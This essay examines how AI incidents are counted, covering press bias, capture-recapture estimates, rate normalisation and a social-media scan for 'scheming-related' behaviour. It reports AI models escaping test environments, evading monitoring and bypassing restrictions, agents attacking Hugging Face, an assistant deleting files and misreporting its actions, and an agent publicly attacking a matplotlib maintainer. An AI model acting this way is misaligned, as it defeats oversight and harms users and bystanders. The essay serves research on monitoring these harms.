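Press interest changes over time, too. Three students, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, grouped the AI Incident Database's reports by their wording in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024). Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. After that, reports about robots declined sharply, while those about wider social effects, such as biased predictive policing, became more common. Generative AI dominated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It seems unlikely that robots suddenly became much safer after 2018, and the students suggest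 that journalists had moved on. The total number of reports dipped in 2022 before surging, but they attribute the dip to the database's own data collection.

Some harms do not make the news in any year. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 447 concern sexualised images or sexual exploitation and 79 concern addiction or compulsive use. It warns against reading these counts as a ranking of dangers, because a fake nude picture circulating in a school gives the police and the local newspaper something definite to act on. No incident received the codebook's label for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, although some children have very probably been affected.

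The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the sample's incidents, the AIAAIC Repository 141 and the AI Incident Database only 47, so the results mostly reflect what one automated system picked up from the news. The researchers cannot show which regions are missing because they did not record the country of each incident. They also warn that the collections may list related events as separate incidents.

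Famous companies attract more coverage than obscure ones. Allmendinger and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with a bias towards English-speaking companies. They linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Google's parent Alphabet. OpenAI's products have so many users that it would probably be near the top of an unbiased list too. But a headline that mentions ChatGPT also attracts more readers than one that names a small firm selling software to local councils.

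Researchers who study protests and wars also depend on newspapers and have long had the same problem. In a 2004 review of newspaper data on protest, Jennifer Earl and colleagues distinguished *selection bias*, when newspapers leave events out, from *description bias*, when they misreport the events they cover. Nils Weidmann later compared press-based records of the war in Afghanistan with the US military's own log and found that the press was more likely to report violence in areas with mobile-phone coverage. A researcher with only the press records might have concluded that mobile phones cause violence. AI monitoring is open to a similar mistake, because chatbot users can screenshot and post their conversations, while people assessed by a credit-scoring model usually have no such record to post.

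### What editors go looking for

Editors can correct some of this bias by looking for incidents in places from which they receive few submissions. In the spring of 2026 Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, searched newspapers and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026 covers the 109 entries added from February to April. Nine of its 22 scam entries concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. These scams typically use a fake video in which a well-known doctor or athlete recommends a medical product. Several of them dated from 2023 or 2024.

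Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election then led Atherton to look more closely at the local press there and to work backwards in time. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 15 appear from their titles to concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. They include fake interviews with voters and videos of a fabricated conflict between two of the country's leaders. One is a medical scam. The other 14 are political and make up more than half of the 25 entries in that category.

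| Group of new entries, May to July 2026 | All entries | Without Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 26 |
| Political influence | 25 | 11 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 19 |
| Robots and vehicles | 18 | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Chatbots and personal risks | 11 | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 11 |
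| Public authorities and civil rights | 8 | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | 5 |

One editor's decision to investigate Kosovo, a small country, changed the database's apparent worldwide ranking. Excluding Kosovo, political influence drops from second place to joint sixth.

These entries are not evidence that Kosovo has an unusual number of political deepfakes, because nobody searched the press of Slovenia or Paraguay equally hard, though Kosovo may in fact have more. Atherton says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The same batch contains groups of older incidents with autonomous vehicles and chatbots, which also partly reflect what the people running the database were working on at the time.

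The search was still worth doing because it preserved events that had received little or no attention outside Kosovo and showed that a determined editor can find many incidents that the usual contributors miss. But the search began because something was already happening in Kosovo, so the country is not a fair sample, and its number of entries per inhabitant can't be applied to the rest of the world.

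### Tens of thousands of episodes inside AI companies

News searches cannot find events that companies keep to themselves. The largest known gap of this kind became public on September 26, 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes from recent months in which advanced AI models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had got around safety restrictions, escaped from closed test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Many of the episodes had not become public, according to Mills's unnamed sources. Ten days before the Axios article, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", Mother Jones reported.

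Most of these tens of thousands of episodes are not known to have caused any real-world harm, so under the OECD's definitions they would be hazards at most. Many came from tests, including some in which the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave, and the total includes failed attempts. Comparing it with the AI Incident Database's 1,800 or so incidents therefore doesn't show that the database is missing more than nine tenths of all AI harm.

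The units used to count incidents also differ. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, but someone going through a company's logs might count every agent separately. Mills does not explain how the investigators counted.

The total also depends on how much the companies test. In one published experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, on a task that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a careful company that tests a great deal could easily have more episodes than a careless one.

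Some of the unpublished episodes probably belong in an incident database. The Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity test, as did another incident already listed, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted on public websites details of a way out of its test environment. Other episodes happened outside testing. Outsiders cannot tell how many did harm, because they see only the cases that the companies or their investigators chose to publish.

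The story also lost some detail as it spread. Mills wrote that "many" of the episodes were unpublished and that they came from both testing and real use. The Mother Jones summary changed "many" to "most" and described the episodes only as a product of safety testing. A monitor that captured only the summary would have recorded a slightly different event.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

If two databases cover the same subject, their overlap can help estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then later check how many fish in a second catch have tags. Epidemiologists use the same method with overlapping lists of patients.

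Suppose that list A contains 100 events, list B contains 80, and 20 events are on both. List A has caught 20 of B's 80 events, or a quarter. If B's events are a fair sample of all events, A should also have caught about a quarter of the total. Since A has 100 events, the total must be about 400. In general:

**estimated total = (events on A × events on B) / events on both**

The estimated total here is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400 events. Together the two lists contain 160 different events (100 + 80 − 20), so about 240 are on neither list.

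The estimate is sensitive to chance because it depends on the small number of events that appear on both lists. It would have been 533 if 15 events had appeared on both, and 320 if 25 had.

Longer lists reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct for sources that the databases share, which is a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that an event on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B, and this is false if both databases use the same newspapers. Suppose again that 400 events happened, but newspapers covered only 200 of them and neither database has any other source. List A has half of the 200 covered events, or 100, so it should also contain half of B's 80, which is 40. The formula then gives 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, which is the number of events the newspapers covered. The estimate leaves out the 200 they ignored.

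The estimate can be too low even if every event has some chance of reaching both lists. Suppose 100 of the 400 events are sensational and 300 are dull. List A includes 70 of the sensational events and 30 of the dull ones, while List B includes 60 and 20. If the lists are otherwise independent, they should share about 42 sensational events (70% of 60) and 2 dull ones (10% of 20). With 44 shared events, the estimated total is only 182.

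| Invented example | On A | On B | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists are independent | 100 | 80 | 20 | **400** | 400 |
| Both use newspapers that cover half the events | 100 | 80 | 40 | **200** | 400 |
| Both find sensational events more easily | 100 | 80 | 44 | **182** | 400 |
| Lists are independent, but the analyst misses 5 matches | 100 | 80 | 15 | **533** | 400 |

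The last row shows an error in the other direction. If the analyst doesn't recognise that entries in different lists describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. Duplicates within a list can also raise the estimate by making the list look longer than it is, so an analyst would have to clean the OECD's list before using it this way.

Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database share many of their sources. A two-list estimate from them would therefore tend to be too low, and would at best approximate the number of events the press covered. Narrow subjects may also have too few cases for such an estimate. The researchers searched both collections for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. After excluding safety tests and general articles, they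 found six individual cases in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor. They do not say how many cases appeared in both. The two-list formula would give 18 cases if only one did, and 6 if all three did.

Medical researchers have used the method to correct comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. In the recorded cases, the yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for personnel who had gone to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who had not. The paper estimates that the true rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The records were missing a larger share of the cases among people who went to the Gulf, which made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. The correction was far from exact, since six methods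 gave totals between 40 and 53 cases for the personnel who had gone.

The same distortion could affect a comparison between, say, chatbots and credit-scoring models. If the press misses a larger share of the harm from credit scoring, the database will understate that harm relative to the harm from chatbots, even if every entry is correct.

With more than two lists, researchers can check whether some of them overlap suspiciously often and adjust for it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) goes further, using several reporting systems to estimate the number of unreported incidents and the number of unreported deaths separately. The estimates are based on which systems reported each known incident and how many people died in it. AI monitors would also need to estimate missed incidents and missed victims separately, because the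 incidents they miss are probably smaller on average than the ones they find. For example, monitors that miss half of all scams may miss fewer than half of the victims.

For AI, the most useful second list would come from sources other than journalists, such as crash filings or hospital records. Its overlap with the news-based databases would better show how much the press leaves out. It still would not capture cases like the rejected job applicant who never learned of the secret score, because a harm that nobody detects cannot appear on either list.

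## Do rising counts mean that AI is doing more harm?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The monthly average in the OECD's monitor rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, and AI News reports a peak of 435 in January 2026.

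The OECD's running total, which includes hazards, kept growing, from about 14,783 on May 9, 2026, to about 17,048 in mid-September and about 19,011 on November 13. It grew by 17 entries a day over the summer and 34 a day in the autumn. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the list in the spring, 63% of its entries were incidents. If that proportion held, there were about 335 incidents a month in the summer, much like 2025, and about 650 a month in the autumn. But some of the autumn's growth may come from the OECD's reclassification of older entries, and the total alone can't show how much, so a November headline saying that AI incidents had doubled since the summer could have been misleading.

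The AI Incident Database also grew faster. Its editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. Judging by the incident numbers, they added about 210 more by mid-November. But these figures count entries by the date the editors created them, and many of the events happened much earlier.

### Totals that keep changing

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, warns that the numbers for past years keep changing. For example, Voice&Data (2026) reported in January 2026 that researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, had counted 346 incidents for 2025. By April, Stanford's count for that year was 362.

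The total for 2025 kept growing after January. Atherton's roundups list 257 entries that the database added from February to July 2026, and they give the date of almost every event. Only 153 of the events happened in 2026. Another 74 happened in 2025, and 26 were older still. If none of those 74 were already included in January's total of 346, the total for 2025 had reached about 420 by the end of July.

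| When someone counted | Incidents in 2025 | Increase over the 233 for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 346 | 48% |
| April 2026 | 362 | 55% |
| End of July 2026 | about 420 | 80% |

The 80% is misleading because the total for 2024 has also grown, by at least 14 late entries. A fair comparison gives both years the same time to collect late entries, and Stanford's comes close. The AI Index had already published the figure of 233 in its 2025 edition, so each total was a few months old when Stanford reported it.

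Equal delays don't make the two years comparable if the editors search harder in one than in the other. Many of the late entries came from Atherton's searches of the Balkan press, which nobody had searched that way a year earlier. Atherton also told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

The total also combines harms that are rising with harms that are falling. More than half of the 2025 incidents in the January count (179 of 346) were deepfakes, which use a synthetic voice, video or image of a person. Booth reports that incidents of misuse had grown eightfold since 2022, and that harmful interactions between people and chatbots were also becoming more common. Incidents of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The 55% increase in the total is therefore very weak evidence of whether, for example, hiring software has become less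 fair.

### Dividing by AI news

Newspapers write far more about AI than they did in 2022, and some of the additional stories are bound to be about incidents. The OECD tries to correct for this by dividing its count of incidents and hazards by the number of all AI-related events in its news feed. The OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD's monitor, describes the share as stable. In either case, the count has risen no faster than AI news overall.

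The flat share is good evidence against the simplest reading of the raw numbers. If journalists had suddenly started to find AI much more harmful, the share should have risen. But AI could still have become either safer or more dangerous, because the amount of news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | First year | Second year, if use grows by half | Second year, if use grows tenfold |
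|---|---|---|---|
| AI news events | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Incidents among them | 3,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 10 billion |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 3 | 6 | 0.9 |

The share is 3% throughout, but reported incidents per use double in one version of the second year and fall by 70% in the other. Dividing by news coverage corrects for use only if coverage and use grow at the same rate, and there is no particular reason why they should. Much AI news is about investments, new laws and computer chips. A stock-market boom could double the coverage without any increase in chatbot use, and the share of incidents would fall.

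The correction for attention is also imperfect because it relies on interest in AI failures rising and falling with interest in AI. After a widely reported death, journalists may look for similar cases for months. They may also report fewer cases of a harm, such as deepfake scams, once it becomes routine.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, also needs careful reading. It sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Over time, some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share does not necessarily mean fewer cases. If a theme has 100 of 1,000 entries in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next, its share halves from 10% to 5%, even though there are 50% more cases. The paper is useful for seeing what the press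 pays attention to, but a regulator can't use it to tell which harms are receding.

### Separate trends for harm and use

To tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous, an analyst needs estimates of harm and use in each of two periods. Mengesha and colleagues built a method that uses these four estimates.

It begins with a *monitoring question*: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject (the people or things at risk), O is the opportunity (whatever exposes them to the harm), R is the risk event (the harm to be counted), and T is the timeframe. The researchers adapted this from a template in medicine that requires doctors to specify the patient, treatment, comparison and outcome before they look for evidence. A headline about "AI incidents" doesn't specify S, O, R or T. The format also prevents mismatched rates, such as injuries to pedestrians divided by the number of robotaxi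 passengers.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure, using the best kind of evidence available:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that companies must file with a regulator.
2. **A combination of partial sources.** To estimate how many people encounter voice-cloning fraud, for instance, an analyst might multiply census figures by the results of a survey on scams.
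3. **Expert judgement**, in the form of a plausible range.
4. **Abstention.** If the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate.

The final result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases supply only the minimum for the harm estimate. A language model reads the database entries, selects those that match the question and estimates how many cases each one covers. In a small test, the model agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

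The next step compares the two trends:

**change in harm per exposure = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) ÷ (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)**

Comparing counts over time has a big advantage over making a single estimate, because errors that stay the same cancel out. If a source records only one harm in twenty in each of two years, its counts are far too low, but the ratio between them is correct. This works only if the source records the same proportion of harms each year.

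The direction of the two trends then places the question in one of four categories:

| Category | Harm per exposure | Exposure | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Continued monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protection for the people still exposed |
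| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | No new measures, but keep what works |

The researchers call a question *unclassifiable* if they can't determine either trend well enough. They also warn that the categories don't measure the scale of a harm. A "mitigating" harm can be enormous and still growing if use grows faster than safety improves.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the number of conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which an American brought up suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

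Most of the increase in database entries came from duplicates, safety tests and general articles. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of matching entries the language model found rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. Individual cases rose only from 2 to 6 in the AI Incident Database and from 1 to 3 in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database's two entries for 2024 are also fewer than the three that the researchers' program requires before it reports a trend.

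Nobody publishes the number of such conversations, so the researchers had to construct it from other sources:

- ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were American. Adding other chatbots in proportion to their share of web traffic gives 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to every chatbot and every month. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
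- OpenAI also published how often its models gave what it considered undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From those figures the researchers estimated 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of a new model, and 8% from October, after an update.

Multiplying the last two gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to about 55% of its earlier level, which falls in the "mitigating" category.

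The yearly totals conceal a much more dramatic story. Filling in the months between the published user numbers with a straight line gives these rough weekly figures:

| | Weekly American users | Users with signs of suicidal planning | Undesired replies | Harmful conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | 165 million | 250,000 | 60% | 150,000 |
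| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, the number of harmful conversations grew nearly fivefold in a year and a half, then fell by four fifths in five months. By December it was slightly lower than at the start, although there were seven times as many users. Harm increased in 2025 if measured by the yearly total, but it had fallen sharply by the end of the year. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and a reversal within one period.

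### How certain is "mitigating"?

The paper gives the "mitigating" category a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These weights look like a forecast made with little confidence, partly because of how the researchers calculate them.

They attach an *uncertainty factor* to each estimate. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and assumed that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are equally large steps. The standard deviation of each estimate on that scale is

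**σ = ln(uncertainty factor) / 1.96**

or 0.35 for harm and 0.21 for exposure. Each enters the final ratio twice, once for each year, so the ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.35² + 2 × 0.21²), or about 0.58. The 95% range for the change in harm per exposure then runs from about 0.18 to 1.7. In other words, the risk per conversation may have fallen by more than four fifths or risen by 70%.

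Most of that range lies below 1. With these inputs, there is about an 82% chance that harm per exposure clearly fell, a 14% chance that it clearly rose, and a 4% chance that the change is too small to count. The researchers subtract the 14% from the 82%, to penalise questions whose direction is in doubt, and divide the remaining 68% or so among the categories. "Mitigating" gets 82/96 of it, which gives the 58.6%. The 82% is the more relevant figure for how likely it is that chatbots became safer per conversation.

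That number is only as reliable as the uncertainty factors, which the researchers describe as rough estimates. The calculation also treats the four errors as independent, which they clearly aren't. The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the rate of undesired replies. If the estimate of users is 30% too high, so are the estimates of harm and exposure, and the error cancels out in the ratio. An error in the 0.15% cancels out too, as long as it is also the same in both years.

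Harm per exposure in this example is therefore just the average rate of undesired replies, weighted by monthly user numbers. It fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the whole fall comes from one company's figures about its own products.

Other companies' chatbots, which had about 40% of the traffic by the end of 2025, may not have improved like ChatGPT. If their rate had stayed at 60% all year, harm per exposure would still have fallen, but only to about 0.7 of its earlier level instead of 0.55, and the year would have had a little over 5 million harmful conversations. If the other chatbots also began at 60%, they could have become very much worse without cancelling out ChatGPT's improvement.

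This reassurance assumes that relevant conversations are spread across chatbots in proportion to traffic, and they may not be. Most of the well-known suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Companion apps, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user, are popular with teenagers. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If vulnerable teenagers have many more such conversations there than the average ChatGPT user, a worsening on those apps could outweigh changes elsewhere, or could be hidden in the national average. The researchers suggest analysing teenagers and companion apps separately.

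Other assumptions affect the totals more than the trend. OpenAI measured undesired replies in challenging conversations, so its rates are probably too high for ordinary ones, and the 4 million may be a large overestimate. It published no figures for models before GPT-4o, so the rate for early 2024 is a guess. The 0.15% comes from a single disclosure in October 2025. If people had been half as likely to confide in a chatbot in 2024 as in 2025, harmful conversations would have more than tripled between the two years, instead of growing by a factor of 1.7, with no change in harm per exposure. Such a shift in behavior is quite possible, since a survey found that the share of American adults who had used a chatbot for health information doubled over the same period.

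A bad reply to a suicidal person is dangerous, but in most of these conversations nobody knows whether an injury followed. Under the OECD's definitions, most of the 4 million would be hazards. The figure doesn't measure how many people came to harm because of a chatbot, and the few documented cases are far too few to show whether that risk per conversation is rising or falling.

### Where the evidence is better, and where it is worse

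Self-driving cars are easier to study because American companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues found that these reports, mostly about damage to property, nearly doubled from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance the cars drove more than tripled, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the number of crashes per million miles fell by 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4.

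That is almost the same improvement as for the chatbots, but the weight on "mitigating" is 91% instead of 58.6%. The weight is higher because companies must file crash reports, so the researchers gave the harm estimates an uncertainty factor of only 1.1.

The weak point is the mileage for 2025, because the industry's own figures stop in May of that year. The researchers started with an estimate of 170 million miles for all of Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025. They scaled this up to the whole industry using the average of Waymo's share of the miles (49%) and its share of the crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate mileage is questionable, since a company with safer cars would have a smaller share of crashes than of miles. The cars became safer per mile whichever share is used, but the size of the improvement varies enough that it might lead to different policies. Crashes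 per mile fall to about 0.46 of the earlier level with 49%, and to about 0.79 with 68%.

Even this result leaves out any accidents the robotaxis prevented. Each robotaxi journey may replace one with a human driver, who might also have crashed. An analyst would need to subtract the prevented accidents to judge whether the cars do harm on balance.

Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition mistake are at the other extreme. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024. However, the language model estimated that the 2024 entries covered between 15 and 71 arrests, compared with six in 2022. Depending on the source and what is counted, the harm was unchanged or up to twelve times as high.

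The use of the software is no easier to measure. State and local police run most of the searches, and nobody keeps a national record of them. The researchers extrapolated from surveys that ended in 2020 and estimated that between 20% and 41% of American jurisdictions used the technology in 2024. That estimate doesn't show how often each police force used it, so the researchers abstained. They did the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial companies and for deepfake investment scams, where failed attempts mostly go unrecorded.

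Abstaining is sensible here, because an analyst who insisted on a trend could get almost any result by choosing between the sources. A government that sees "unclassifiable" knows exactly what to collect, namely the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed. But harms with poor data never get a warning label, and the press and the databases often miss those harms too.

### An index for insurers

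Insurers have to price policies that cover many kinds of failure at once, so they can't wait for a separate answer to each question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore divides its incident index by a similar index of AI use. If the ratio falls, incidents have grown more slowly than use.

An index of this sort depends heavily on which series it includes, so the study recalculates it leaving out one series at a time, then two at a time. If the trend changes direction when one series is left out, the trend came from that series. This is a good test of whether a single odd source has produced the result, but it can't detect an error that all the sources share, such as growing press interest in AI failures. The study treats the biases of the two indexes separately, and also discusses whether the indexes measure the right things at all.

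A crude calculation shows why that last problem is serious. According to the study, companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. The AI Incident Database's count grew by 55%. Dividing 1.55 by 4 gives 0.39, so incidents per dollar would seem to have fallen by about 60%.

This result is nearly worthless. More than half of the year's incidents involved deepfakes, and many of those came from scammers who don't appear in any figure for corporate spending, so the numerator and denominator describe different people using different products. Spending is also a doubtful measure of use, because companies can use more AI for the same money when prices fall. The study's own indexes each use more than one series, which should make them less fragile, but any broad ratio has some of the same mismatch. Mengesha and colleagues avoid it by making the analyst define the subject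 and the opportunity first, but the answer then covers only one kind of harm.

Insurers also care about the size of losses, which neither method measures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If incidents per use fell by half while the average loss grew tenfold, the technology would look twice as safe by that ratio, but the insurer's expected cost per use would rise fivefold.

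## Can posts by users reveal failures that the press misses?

When a coding assistant deletes a developer's files and then gives a false account of what it did, journalists seldom hear about it, but the developer may post a screenshot. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches X for such posts and produced the tally of more than 300 cases for July 2026. Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre describe the method in *Scheming in the wild*.

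The researchers were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an AI system works towards something its user or developer does not want and hides this. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the situations were artificial, and a model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. News-based databases were not much help either, because the press rarely reports on an agent that oversteps its permissions inside a software firm. The researchers found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the cases they collected.

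### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

They gathered posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and reduced them in four stages.

| Stage | What is left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts that mention AI along with a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| First filter | Posts that a cheap language model considers possibly relevant | 183,420 |
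| Scoring | Posts to which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Deduplication | Separate incidents | 698 |

The search used more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 basic terms such as "disobey" and "without permission". The first model removed 94.6% of the posts, even though its instructions were to keep a post when in doubt. The second model's instructions were instead to choose the lower score when unsure between two, and to assume an ordinary error when it could not distinguish one from scheming.

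The score measures how strong and credible the evidence is, although the severity of the behaviour also counts towards the highest marks.

| Score | Meaning, in short | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | No evidence, or an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited misbehaviour | 152 |
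| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the 698 incidents got the lowest qualifying score. With a threshold of 6, the researchers would have reported 182.

A case can also score 5 without being scheming in the full sense, because either misalignment or covertness is enough. For example, an agent that openly ignores an instruction qualifies. The researchers therefore call the 698 cases "scheming-related", and it would be wrong to report them as 698 cases of AI scheming.

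Not all of the cases are incidents under the OECD's definition, which requires harm, and some are hazards at most. The Observatory scores harm separately, and most of the harm it found was minor or easy to reverse, such as deleted files that the user could restore from a backup.

The one case that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An AI agent submitted a change to its code, and the volunteer who maintains the library rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post, apparently without being asked, that attacked the volunteer by name and alleged prejudice. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which were not explicitly written to provoke such an attack.

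This case is convincing largely because of evidence from outside the original screenshots. The blog post was public, the volunteer wrote an account, and the owner came forward, although outsiders have to trust that the published instructions were the real ones. Most of the 516 cases with a score of 5 have much less supporting evidence.

### How well does the scoring work?

To test the scoring, the researchers chose 52 posts. Some contained examples of the behaviours they were looking for, and others had matched the search terms but contained none. Two experts scored each post by hand, and the researchers took the average as the consensus. If the two scores were more than two points apart, the experts instead discussed the post until their scores converged. Nine language models then each scored every post three times.

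Agreement was measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and it was also the most consistent of the nine models across runs.

The model scored posts about as well as another expert would have, rather than better. Its agreement with the average of two experts' scores is not comparable to the experts' agreement with each other, because an average contains less random error than one person's scores and is easier to agree with. A third expert who agreed with each of the other two at 0.70 would reach about 0.76 with their average. Even this comparison may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, and the top scorer in such a selection has usually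 had some luck.

Matching an expert is a good result for a difficult judgement. However, the test covered only the scoring stage, so it does not show how many genuine cases the first filter discarded. It was also far too small to establish how many of the 895 posts are genuine cases.

### A tiny error rate applied to 183,420 posts

Even if all 895 posts are genuine cases, they make up less than half a percent of the posts that Claude scored. False alarms are therefore an even bigger danger here than in the OECD's news filter, where a few percent of the events are real incidents.

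If Claude wrongly gave even 0.2% of irrelevant posts a score of 5 or more, the result would be about 367 false entries.

| Share of irrelevant posts that wrongly score 5 or more | False entries | Share of the 895 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 92 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 367 | 41% |
| 0.4% | 734 | 82% |

The 52 test posts are too few to tell these rows apart. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant, a model with an error rate of 0.2% would have had a 90% chance of raising no false alarms. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the researchers would need to test the model on about 1,500 irrelevant posts and see no false alarms.

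Having people read a random sample of the 895 would be a check that takes much less work. If experts read 200 of them and accepted 180, about 90% of the list would be sound, give or take four percentage points. The researchers read individual incidents and looked into the background of some, but they concentrated on high scores and behaviours of special interest, so their reading is weak evidence about the typical post with a score of 5.

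False alarms would inflate the total, but they do not necessarily explain why it rose. The first filter passed 31,159 posts in the first month and 53,449 in the last. If 0.2% of these were wrongly counted as incidents each month, there would be about 62 false entries in the first month and 107 in the last. The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, so about 3 and 212 of them would be genuine. The real increase would then be proportionally larger than the reported one.

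The trend is less reliable if the error rate changed. A rise from 0.2% to 0.6% could produce the entire increase without any genuine incidents. That extreme is implausible, given cases like matplotlib, but a smaller change is easy to imagine. In October, a typical irrelevant post might have shown a chatbot getting a fact wrong, which is obviously an ordinary error. By March, more of them probably showed an agent misunderstanding an instruction and deleting the wrong folder, which looks a lot like disobedience.

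### Why did the count rise almost fivefold?

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, between two "months" of 32 days each. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, and the number that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. The researchers' statistical tests practically rule out chance as the explanation for the rise in incidents, but they don't show which of several possible causes was responsible.

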